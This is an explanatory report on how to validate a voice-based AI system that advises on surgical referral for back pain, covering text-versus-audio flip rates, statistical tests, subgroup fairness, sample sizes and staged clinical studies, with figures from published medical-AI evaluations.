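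When the models received the original discharge letters and test reports, their kappas ranged from −0.47 to 0.22. Adding a summary of the European guideline raised the kappa of the best model, DeepSeek-R1, to 0.40. When the models received the guideline and a short summary of each patient's relevant facts, written by doctors, the best kappa was 0.63. The models seemed to handle the guideline well enough but had trouble finding the facts in long, untidy documents. A patient's spoken account is also long and untidy, so testing the back-pain system on neatly written cases would probably overstate its performance.

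Roeschl and colleagues ran every query ten times. GPT-3.5 recommended open surgery for a 72-year-old woman in one run and a catheter procedure in another. PaLM 2, a Google model, was more consistent but still recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man whose only other condition was high blood pressure, after inventing "severe frailty" and previous heart surgery. Repeated runs can show that a model's answers are inconsistent, but they don't catch errors it makes every time.

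A simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart beat all the models on the original records, though it received the relevant facts already organized. The best models matched it only when they had the doctors' summaries. Any test of the back-pain system should include a similar baseline, such as a short set of referral rules applied to a checklist. If the rules do as well, the clinic has little reason to accept the risks of an audio model.

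All nine models are now old, the records were in German, and the patients came from one hospital. More importantly for back pain, the heart team saw only patients whom other doctors had already selected for a procedure, so the study tested the choice between two operations, not whether to operate. The study also acknowledges that a team's decisions are partly subjective, though it found no substantial departures from the guideline.

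### The same case as text, transcript and audio

The core of the test set is cases that the system receives in several forms. For the back-pain system, each case needs an accurate written version, a speech recogniser's transcript and a recording. Comparing the system's answers to the written version and the transcript shows the effect of recognition errors. With the recording, the speaker's voice and any weakness in reasoning from sound can also affect the answers.

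Tam and Chen used these forms but reported only overall rates, not flip rates. Suppose a developer runs 170 cases as text and as audio and gets these results:

| | Audio: surgery | Audio: no surgery |
|---|---|---|
| **Text: surgery** | 25 | 20 |
| **Text: no surgery** | 20 | 105 |

The model recommends surgery for 45 of the 170 patients (26.5%) with either input method. But when patients speak, 20 lose a recommendation for surgery and another 20 gain one. The input method therefore changes the advice for 40 patients, a flip rate of 23.5%.

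McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the cases that changed. If b cases changed from yes to no and c from no to yes, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. In the example, b and c are both 20, so the statistic is 0. McNemar's test detects whether the changes favour one direction but doesn't measure how many there are, so a developer also has to report the flip rate.

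Tam and Chen did not publish the paired answers, but the test can still be applied to some of their results. GPT-4o-mini gave a recommendation for 45 patients from text and 9 from audio. The statistic is 36 if all 9 were among the 45 (b = 36, c = 0) and 24 if none were (b = 45, c = 9), so the fall is significant either way. Whether Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise from 47 to 54 is significant depends on how many patients' advice changed. If only seven changed, all in the same direction, an exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.016. If 101 changed, the statistic is 0.49, which is well within what chance would produce.

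**Equivalence.** A small test can miss a real difference between text and audio, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. It's better to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and test whether the true difference is smaller. *IHBench* (2026), which tests how voice agents recover from interruptions, used this method on 2,568 paired results from six configurations of Gemini. Scores from audio and text were equivalent to within 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine configurations of open models did about 8 points worse from audio. Individual answers can change even when average scores are equivalent, so this test doesn't replace the flip rate either.

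**Repeated runs.** Some of the changes between text and audio would also occur if the system received the same recording twice. If a model recommends surgery for a borderline patient in 90% of runs, two separate runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. In a test made up entirely of such patients, a flip rate of 23.5% between text and audio would be only slightly above the rate expected from randomness alone. The developer therefore has to run the text and audio versions of each case several times and report how often repeats disagree.

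Taking the majority answer from three runs reduces this noise, so that two majority answers for the same borderline patient disagree about 5% of the time. But if the clinic's product gives a single answer, the test should measure the randomness of a single run. Developers should also test with the product's settings. Roeschl and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, a study of voice agents, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) left it at 1.0 because setting it to zero hides the variation without making the answers more reliable.

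The paired method can also test whether details that should not matter change the recommendation. TM Magazine, summarising NICE's advice, lists body mass index, smoking and psychological distress as factors that should not influence a referral for surgery. A developer can add "I smoke twenty a day" to the back-pain patient's account and count how often the recommendation changes.

### Real recordings, noise and instructions

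Synthetic speech lets a developer change the voice while keeping the words the same, but it leaves out much of how patients talk. Michael and colleagues studied calls that an automated agent made to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long, compared with 13% in a widely used collection of acted dialogues. Three models were about 8 points less accurate at detecting frustration in the real calls than in the acted dialogues, even when the researchers chose acted turns of similar length. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points.

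The phone line did not cause the difference. When the researchers passed the acted recordings through a simulated phone line, one model's accuracy fell by about a point and another's rose by about three. So a developer can't make actors' recordings realistic just by lowering the sound quality. The test set needs recordings of real patients who have agreed to their use. The developer can have a person transcribe each recording accurately and a synthesiser read the transcript aloud, then compare the system's advice on the two versions to see how much the synthetic tests miss.

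The developer can use the same design to test noise, by adding it to recordings that the system has already handled and counting the changes in its output. The tests should include other people talking as well as steady noise, because background speech harmed performance far more than steady noise did in Jiang and colleagues' consultations. If a relative answers for the patient, as is likely in a clinic, the findings list should attribute the answer to the relative, or at least not to the patient.

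The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the recording. In the calls to eye patients, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of 39 frustrated one-word answers when the instructions told it to listen to how the patient spoke, but only 4 when it was given the general instructions used for text. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, a review, also lists inconsistent answers to different prompts among the obstacles to clinical use. Test results therefore apply only to the model and instructions tested, and no longer describe the product if the developer rewords the instructions.

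### Incomplete and contradictory histories

Patients forget things, and some mention a symptom only if asked. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* recommends testing models with missing information, conflicting data and several illnesses at once, because a model that does well on simple questions may fail on these. For example, a developer can take a complete back-pain case and remove one important fact, such as whether the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The right output may then be "not enough information", ideally with the question the doctor should ask.

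In the test by Singh and colleagues, the retellings in patients' own words often left the age implicit, and each retelling that didn't give the age as a number widened the accuracy gap by about 2 points. This is another reason to take the date of birth from the clinic's records.

A test for contradictions could include a patient who says "no numbness" and later mentions that the left foot "feels like cotton wool", or a medicines list with a strong painkiller that the patient denies taking. The system should report either conflict to the doctor. If it silently chooses one version, the test should count that as a failure even if the recommendation is right.

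Testing whether the system abstains at the right times requires two error rates: how often it gives advice when a necessary fact is missing, and how often it declines when the account is complete. The first rate isn't enough because a system that always abstained would score perfectly on it and be useless. In the heart-valve study, some models gave no usable answer in up to 54% of cases, but Roeschl and colleagues counted refusals for lack of information together with answers outside the permitted options. A developer should count these separately, since a refusal may be correct while recommending an unrelated operation is always an error.

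### How many cases without a failure

Missing a patient with danger signs is the worst error the back-pain system could make, so a developer would hope to see none in testing. How much that proves depends on the number of cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns that seeing no events doesn't prove that a treatment is safe.

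If the system has no failures in 300 test cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the developer can say the rate is below 1%. Saying it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. Participants in MHRA's workshop pointed out that even a low failure rate can harm many people when a product is widely used. If 10,000 patients with danger signs used a system with a 1% failure rate, it would miss 100 of them.

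The cases have to be independent. A developer who writes 40 danger-sign histories and has a synthesiser read each in 75 voices gets 3,000 recordings, but only 40 different stories. If the system handles them all, the upper limit on the failure rate for a new patient's story is closer to 3/40, or 7.5%. Michael and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by resampling whole calls in their later analyses, because answers from the same patient tend to be similar. The rule also applies within subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, so 3,000 cases without a failure from native speakers provide little evidence about patients with a strong accent.

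Danger signs are rare among people with back pain, so a random sample of consultations would contain few of them, and the developer has to collect or write such cases deliberately. The resulting limit applies only to patients with danger signs.

### Failures that a good average can't offset

Suppose the back-pain system gives the right output in 97% of 1,000 cases but misses 5 of the 20 patients with new bladder trouble. Doctors would not want it assessing patients on arrival, despite its high average accuracy. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes a way to stop such a system. Developers would state the intended use in advance, and clinicians would judge which failures are critical. The system would have to pass a separate safety gate in each area, and a good result in one could not make up for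 a failure in another.

The framework has six domains. For the back-pain system, they might translate into these questions:

| Hussein's domain | Question for the back-pain system |
|---|---|
| Recognising clinically important speech | Does "no numbness" survive? |
| Preserving the intended meaning | Does "my foot's gone to sleep" become a possible nerve symptom? |
| Local clinical grounding | Does the advice fit the guidelines and services available locally? |
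| Recognising risk and passing the patient to a person | Is there someone at the clinic to respond to a same-day alert? |
| Understanding spoken output and being able to act on it | Can the patient follow the tablet's instructions and do what they ask? |
| Governance | Who investigates a missed case and can switch the system off? |

The usual tests of a model stop once it has produced an answer, but the fourth and fifth domains also cover what happens afterwards. For example, an alert is no use if the receptionist who should receive it has gone home. Hussein gives the example of a hypothetical system that follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery. A missed warning sign could prevent its deployment even if its average performance was good.

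Hussein calls the framework "an untested conceptual proposal, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet shown that clinics can apply it or that patients do better when clinics use it. It deliberately sets no universal numerical thresholds, so a developer and a clinic would have to agree on thresholds themselves.

Allowing no critical failures gives developers a reason to test fewer cases. A system that misses one danger sign in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300 cases, but only a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000. The pass criterion therefore has to specify the number of cases as well as the number of failures allowed, and the developer has to commit to both before the first run.

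## Testing across groups of patients

A back-pain system that refers 95% of the patients who need a surgeon could still miss every one of those patients who has a speech impairment. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case. Let S be the overall sensitivity, here the share of patients needing a referral whom the system refers, and x the group's share of those patients. The group's own sensitivity can then be as low as

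S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x.

If people with speech impairments make up 5% of the patients who need a referral, the formula gives a lowest possible sensitivity of 1 − 0.05/0.05, or zero, for that group. The minimum is higher for larger groups, but it can still be well below the average. Walston and colleagues apply the formula to a product that reads chest X-rays with an average sensitivity of 84%. Women made up about 47% of the patients in its studies, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. A developer therefore has to report results for each subgroup, meaning each part of the patient population that shares a trait such as age or accent.

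### Which groups to test

The most detailed guidance on choosing groups is STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health data that Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. It asks developers to name the groups at risk of worse results before testing, using earlier research, clinical experts and people with relevant experience of their own. For the back-pain system, the list might look like this:

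| Group | Why results may differ | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accent and dialect | Recognisers make more errors with some accents, and some models' answers shift with accent | Where the patient grew up, and how they describe their accent |
| Second-language speakers | Their choice of words differs as well as their pronunciation | First language, and years of speaking English |
| Age | Older voices are harder to recognise, and several models recommended less surgery for them | Date of birth |
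| Sex | One model recommended surgery nearly 10 points less often for women's voices | Sex, and gender if the patient wishes |
| Speech or hearing impairment | Slurred speech multiplies recognition errors, and a patient who mishears a question answers a different one | The condition, and its severity as rated by a speech therapist |
| Illness that alters the voice | A model may take a hoarse voice for an old one | Colds, asthma and similar problems on the day |
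| Interpreter or relative | Someone else chooses the words | Who spoke, and for which answers |
| Device and setting | Microphones and rooms change the sound | Device model, room and background noise |

Validation should report results for second-language speakers separately, even if the system handles their accent perfectly. Russian, for example, generally uses one word for both leg and foot, so a Russian speaker may say "my leg is numb" when only their foot is numb. The system would transcribe the sentence correctly and still record the wrong finding.

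Some patients who need an interpreter will get the tablet despite the exclusion. For this group, the developer mainly has to test whether the system detects a second speaker and alerts the doctor.

Broad labels can hide important differences between groups. For example, "non-native speaker" averages results for Dutch and Vietnamese speakers, which may be very different. Alderman and colleagues warn that merging groups into "other" or "mixed" can hide them in the same way.

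### Labels and consent

Clinic records include a patient's date of birth and sex, and sometimes ethnicity. They seldom include accent or years of speaking English, because clinics don't need these for prescribing or billing. A record may show that a patient has Parkinson's disease but not how slurred their speech is. Published evidence often omits even routine labels. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, cite a review of 692 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which only 3.6% of validation datasets included patients' race or ethnicity and 81.6% of reports omitted age.

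A developer could ask listeners to guess the missing labels, but the guesses would often be wrong, as they would have been for 23% of the volunteers Tam and Chen checked. Wrong labels make gaps between groups look smaller because they mix the groups together. Suppose a developer sorts patients by ear into two equal groups, older and younger, and 18% of each group belong in the other. A true 10-point gap in sensitivity would then appear as 6.4 points.

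Alderman and colleagues recommend that people report their own traits wherever possible. Listeners' ratings are still useful for testing whether a model reacts to how old someone sounds. Tam and Chen's requirement that annotators agree suits a controlled experiment, but excludes people who sound much older or younger than they are.

The clinic can collect the labels on a short form before the recording, with "prefer not to say" as an option for every question. Patients should be able to refuse the use of their recording for testing and still get the same care. Privacy needs care because a voice can identify a person, and so can a rare combination of labels, such as being the only Welsh-speaking man with ALS at a village practice. Where details could identify or endanger someone, Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing them only as group totals. They also recommend reporting the proportion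 of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", which matters here because the system may work least well for the patients who decline.

People with aphasia may be left out of the test unless someone reads the consent form aloud to them in short sentences. Alderman and colleagues provided audio recordings of all the text in their survey, and a clinic could do the same.

### Measures within each group

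For each group g, the developer counts the patients whom the system correctly refers (true positives, TP), wrongly fails to refer (false negatives, FN), correctly does not refer (true negatives, TN) and wrongly refers (false positives, FP). Then

sensitivity_g = TP_g / (TP_g + FN_g)

specificity_g = TN_g / (TN_g + FP_g).

The largest gap is the highest group sensitivity minus the lowest, and the developer can calculate the same gap for specificity. A system with a small gap can still miss many cases in every group. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested a model on 62,285 patients and accepted a gap of up to 10 percentage points in the share of readmissions the model missed. The largest gap was 3.4 points, between ethnic groups, but the model missed at least 37% of readmissions in every ethnic group. A developer should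 therefore set a minimum sensitivity for each group as well as a maximum gap.

Validation should also test each group at the decision threshold the clinic will use. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) set each model's cut-offs for the whole population and compared groups at them. It treated a gap as substantial only when the groups' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. This rule is stricter than an ordinary significance test and will miss some real gaps, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is significant.

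Calibration measures whether the system's stated probabilities are right. Within group g, it requires

P(patient needs referral | stated probability = p, group = g) = p.

If the system gives each of 100 patients with Glasgow accents a 30% chance of needing a referral, about 30 of them should need one. The back-pain system gives one of four outputs, so the developer would have to make it produce a probability too, or estimate one from the share of repeated runs in which it outputs "refer".

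A system can be miscalibrated for a group of patients even when it treats everyone's information identically. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (a 2025 paper) found that when the same information corresponded to different risks in different groups, models were miscalibrated for those groups unless they were given group membership. This is another reason to give the back-pain system the patient's age from the records.

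The developer should also measure how often the model's advice changes when only the voice changes (the flip rate), allowing for changes that occur when the same recording is run twice. For accent, this measure needs no panel of surgeons, because two patients with the same history and different accents should get the same advice, whatever the right advice is. Sensitivity and specificity need a panel or another reference standard, and they also depend on which patients are in each group. If the older patients in a test have more complicated histories, the model's sensitivity may be lower for them for reasons unrelated to their voices.

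### Why equal referral rates are the wrong target

Referring the same share of patients from every group may be unfair when some groups need more referrals. Spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal around the nerves, is more common in older people, so more of them may need to see a surgeon. In this invented example, older patients are twice as likely as younger ones to need a referral. System A is equally accurate in both groups, while System B refers 15% of each group and makes the best possible choice of patients within that limit.

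| | 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need a referral | 200 | 100 |
| **System A** refers | 220 | 135 |
| Of these, need it | 180 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| **System B** refers | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, need it | 150 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 100% |

System B fails to refer 50 older patients who need a surgeon and refers 50 younger patients who don't. It would still look better than System A in an audit that checked only referral rates.

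System A's performance also differs between the age groups. Of the older patients it refers, 82% need the referral, compared with 67% of the younger ones. When need differs between groups, an imperfect system with the same sensitivity and specificity in both can't also be right equally often when it refers a patient. The developer has to decide which errors matter most. For the back-pain system, sensitivity probably matters more, because a patient who is never referred misses the surgeon's check.

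All of this assumes that the test measures need correctly. Alderman and colleagues describe how Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm for allocating healthcare resources. Its developers had used past healthcare costs to estimate need, and because Black patients had historically received too few resources, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Past referrals could similarly understate older patients' need if doctors have been slow to refer them.

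### How many patients each group needs

The number of patients needed to estimate a sensitivity p to within d, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 patients. Walston and colleagues calculated the same number for software that detects tuberculosis. All 139 must need a referral, because sensitivity is measured only in patients who do. If one patient in ten needs a referral, the developer has to recruit about 1,390 patients per group, and over 11,000 for eight groups.

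One person can count towards several groups, so a 75-year-old woman with a Polish accent contributes to three. But rare groups raise the total again. If one patient in 50 has slurred speech, a clinic that recruits patients as they arrive would need to recruit about 69,500 to include 1,390 of them.

Comparing groups takes still more patients than estimating each one. *KAISEN* (2026), on fairness audits of clinical risk models, gives a formula for the smallest gap a test can reliably detect. With an 80% chance of detection and n patients who need a referral in the smaller group, it is approximately

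2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

With 139 patients who need a referral in each group, the smallest detectable gap is about 12 points, so a system that caught 90% of surgical patients in one group and 82% in another would probably pass as fair. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 690 patients who need a referral in each group. If one patient in ten needs a referral, that means 6,900 patients per group. *KAISEN* reports similar results from simulations, with a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap from 8,000 patients per group and 88% from 12,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark had 8,000 patients, and the median subgroup had 308.

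### Ways to reduce the burden

A developer can deliberately recruit patients who need a referral, for example from surgeons' clinics. With 139 who need a referral and 139 who don't in each group, eight groups take about 2,200 people, a fifth of the original number. But patients in a surgeon's clinic have already been referred, so the sample would miss people whose doctor misunderstood their accent and sent them home, the patients the test most needs to include. The developer would also have to correct for the artificial mix. At 90% sensitivity and specificity, 90% of the system's referrals are right when half the patients need one, but only 50% are right when one in ten does.

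Another option is a pooled statistical model, which combines a group's own results with those of all the patients. Suppose the system refers 14 of 20 surgical patients with slurred speech (70%), and 90% of surgical patients overall. A model that gives the overall result the weight of 20 extra patients would estimate (14 + 18) / (20 + 20), or 80%. With 200 patients and the same 70%, the estimate would be about 72%, because the group's own results would far outweigh the 20 extra patients. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it assumes that the groups resemble each other. If the system really does perform worse for patients with slurred speech, pooling makes the problem look smaller, especially when the group is small. Developers should publish the raw count next to the pooled estimate.

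Cloning voices is the cheapest way to test across groups of patients, and it suits the flip rate because the words stay the same while the voice changes. But it adds no patients, so it can't replace the 139 people needed to estimate sensitivity.

Cloned speech can also be unrealistically easy to understand. An automatic tool rated Tam and Chen's finished speech 0.97 for intelligibility, and they kept only the clearest version of each sentence, which removes some of the unclear speech that causes trouble in a clinic. A cloned voice also doesn't reproduce the way a person with aphasia searches for words.

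Real recordings include all of this, but the voice, the words, the illness and the microphone vary together, so you can't tell from a gap between groups what caused it. One compromise is to ask patients to read a standard history aloud after telling their own. The voices are then real and the words identical, though reading sounds different from talking, and some patients can't read the text. Evaluators could reasonably measure sensitivity and specificity on patients' own accounts, and use cloned voices and read-aloud histories to find out why a gap exists.

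Finally, the developer can narrow the intended use to the groups with enough evidence. This is honest and may be the right choice for a first version. But the clinic then has to identify the excluded patients when they arrive and offer them something as good, such as a longer appointment. Otherwise, people with Parkinson's disease would wait longer for the same advice. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that identical performance in every group may not be achievable, and that a model with known weaknesses can still be useful if its developers publish them and work to improve results for the groups it serves poorly. For the back-pain system, publishing the weakness would help most if it came with an instruction, such as to give patients with slurred speech a written questionnaire.

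### Overlapping groups and chance findings

A system may work acceptably for older patients and for patients with strong accents, yet fail older patients with strong accents. Checking every combination of traits quickly becomes impossible because the groups get too small. If each of the eight traits had only two values, there would be 256 combinations, and 11,000 patients would average 43 per combination, about four of whom would need a referral. In *KAISEN*'s benchmark, the smallest combined group, Black patients without insurance, had 30 people.

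With so few people, a fixed limit on the gap can mislead. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) compared fixed limits with tests that account for group size, using standard criminal justice and income datasets. In a small combined group, the fixed limit signalled unfairness although the confidence interval was too wide to support it. In a large group, it missed a difference that the data did support. For the smallest groups, where standard tests are unreliable, the paper uses Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values for the gap. A clinic that saw a range from −5 to +30 points would know that nobody can yet say how well the system serves these patients, which is more useful than a report of "no significant difference".

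Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Eight groups and four measures make 32 tests. If the tests were independent and the system performed equally well for every group, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but with 32 tests it roughly doubles the number of patients needed to detect a given gap.

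Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real gaps easier to miss, and in a safety test, missing a real gap is usually worse than investigating a false one. STANDING Together suggests a better approach by separating the groups that developers name in advance from those they explore afterwards. Developers could act on any serious gap in a named group without this correction, and treat a surprising gap in any other group as a reason to test again on new patients.

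### What guidance asks for and what products report

More than 350 people from 58 countries, including patients and regulators, contributed to the STANDING Together recommendations. Eleven of the recommendations concern how developers use data. Developers should report performance in each named group, compare it with the other groups and the overall result, and include a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. Where a group is missing or has worse results, they should state the clinical risk and plan how to monitor and reduce it. The other 18 recommendations cover how to document a dataset, including which devices recorded the data and whether any of it is synthetic. A developer who tests with cloned voices would therefore have to disclose that.

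The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator adopts them. They set no minimum group size and no maximum acceptable gap between groups. They also do not endorse statistical methods that adjust a model until its results are equal across groups, because the validity of these methods is still being studied. Their example traits include disability and languages spoken, but not accent.

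Few makers of authorised products report what STANDING Together asks for. Salih and colleagues searched 1,105 public summaries of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2021 and 2025, and found evidence on fairness, mostly results by subgroup, in 130. They report this as 25% of the 519 summaries that passed their screening, but the other 586 contained no relevant evidence, so the share of all summaries is about 12%. Among the 519, the proportion rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. The audit covers only what companies disclosed, and some may have given the FDA subgroup results that the public can't see.

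*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices and found a reported clinical study for 505. Of these, 28.7% gave information by sex and 23.2% by age. These figures may overstate how often companies reported how well a device worked for each group, since the audit also recorded whether they described the patients in it.

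Published research provides little information on how well products work in different groups of patients. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the make-up of their patients by age, sex or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the number of patients and the product's performance by group. Newer studies and studies funded by the manufacturer were no more likely than others to report performance by group.

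*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the official package inserts of 20 AI radiology products in Japan. None of the inserts gave results by age, sex or ethnicity, but three gave them by scanner manufacturer. One chest X-ray product detected 67.3% of abnormalities on one manufacturer's images and 61.4% on another's. A speech product may well show similar differences between microphones.

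Most of the audited products analyse images, and none of the four audits looked specifically for results by accent, first language or speech impairment. A standard format could make it clear when such results are missing. Walston and colleagues favour a short label like the one on food packaging, and the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* includes an example of a model card, a brief standard summary of a model. A doctor would learn more from a line on the back-pain system's card reading "slurred speech: 20 surgical patients, 14 referred" than from an overall sensitivity of 90%.

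## Studies with real patients and clinicians

Tests on recorded cases don't show what happens when a patient answers the tablet's questions live and a doctor acts on its advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to choose a response and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some had help from a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used their usual methods at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

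When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named relevant conditions more often than the people using the models and chose the right response about as often.

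In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message described only part of the problem. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

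Neither scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with another language model playing the patient predicted these failures. The simulated conversations went better than those with human participants. The participants were not ill, and a patient with back pain knows their own leg symptoms better than a volunteer knows a scenario. The models are also old, and no doctor was involved. But a patient can leave out the same things when talking to a tablet, so the developer has to test the system with people.

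### Four stages of evidence

Medical researchers usually increase a new system's influence over care in steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out such steps for software that chooses heart-rhythm drugs. The table applies the main ones to the back-pain system and lists the reporting guideline for each, which is a checklist of what a paper should disclose. Following the guideline helps readers judge whether a study is sound, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

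| Stage | Who acts on the output | What it can show | What it can't show | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past recordings | Nobody | Accuracy and flip rates, by subgroup | Whether the system asks good questions | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Shadow mode | Nobody, except in emergencies | Performance on the clinic's own patients and equipment | Whether the advice changes care | None specific to this stage |
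| Small supervised study | Doctors and patients, with a supervisor watching | Whether people can use the system, and frequent dangers | Rare harms, or whether patients do better | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | Doctors in one group | Effects on referrals and health | Rare harms, or the effects of later versions | SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI |

### Past recordings and shadow mode

Testing on past recordings is cheap, can't harm the patients, and can supply enough cases for subgroup tests. But the patients in the recordings were answering a doctor, so if the doctor never asked about bladder control, the recording can't show whether the system would have asked. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for studies that develop or evaluate language models, calls for details of the prompts, any extra training, the outputs and any updates.

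The results also depend on who judges the cases. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model checks clinicians' typed notes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an audit of 100 uses of an early version, in which Penda's own quality team rated no response unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024. Its physician panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's first notes in 118 cases.

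If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful ones, so the two reviews must have used different standards or different cases. A developer can reduce this problem by having outside specialists define harm before anyone sees the system's answers.

In shadow mode, the system runs on live cases, but the people giving care don't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital trust that did this with X-ray software before letting radiologists see its results. For the back-pain system, patients would talk to the tablet before the appointment, and the GP would decide without seeing its advice. The developer would learn how often patients stop before finishing, how often a relative answers for them, how many patients fall outside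 the intended use, and whether the subgroup results hold in this clinic.

Shadow mode is harder with speech than with X-rays for two reasons. First, a patient may tell the tablet about new bladder trouble and then not mention it to the doctor, so the clinic can't hide every output. A duty clinician outside the study team should receive the same-day alerts. Second, talking to the tablet may change the consultation, because the patient has just rehearsed the story and may tell the doctor a shorter version.

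Shadow mode also lets the clinic compare the system's advice with its doctors' decisions. Turan, Baydemir and colleagues (2026) similarly compared ChatGPT and Gemini with doctors deciding who could leave intensive care, in *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions*. As with past referrals, high agreement may only mean that a system shares the doctors' habits. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers describe and report shadow-mode studies in very different ways and that no formal guidance exists. Before starting, the developer and the clinic therefore have to write down their own conditions for moving to the next stage.

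### Treatments that patients never received

Neither past recordings nor shadow mode can show how a patient would have fared with a treatment they didn't get. Suppose 100 fit and 100 frail patients have the same back problem. Surgery would help 80% of the fit patients and 60% of the frail ones, and exercise would help 60% and 40% respectively, so surgery adds 20 percentage points in both groups. Surgeons operate on 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones.

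Of the 100 patients who have surgery, 76 improve (64 fit and 12 frail). Of the 100 who exercise, 44 improve (12 fit and 32 frail). The records make surgery look 32 percentage points better than exercise, instead of 20, because the surgeons mostly chose fit patients, who would have done better anyway.

*AI as an intervention* recommends a method called causal off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared if someone had chosen their treatments differently. A simple version gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them:

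V = (1/n) Σ yᵢ / eᵢ.

The sum covers the patients who received the treatment that the system would have recommended. For each of them, y is 1 if the patient improved and 0 if not, and e is the probability that a patient of that kind received that treatment. The total number of patients is n. If the system would operate on everyone, each fit surgical patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each frail one as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (64 × 1.25 + 12 × 5) / 200, or 70%, which is the true figure for this example.

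The method works only if the records contain whatever the doctors based their choices on. If a surgeon decided against operating because the patient was slow to get out of a chair, and nobody wrote that down, the weights will be wrong. Some patients of each kind must also have had each treatment. If no frail patient ever had surgery, e is zero and the formula can't estimate how frail patients would do after surgery.

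A back-pain system could cause this gap in the records. If it steers older-sounding patients away from surgeons, the clinic will soon have almost no data on how such patients do after an operation, and a developer who retrains the system on those data may strengthen the bias. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, describe the general problem, called performative prediction, in which a model's output changes care and so changes the data that later models learn from. The clinic will also notice wrong referrals much more than missed ones, because surgeons examine only the patients the system refers.

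### A small supervised study

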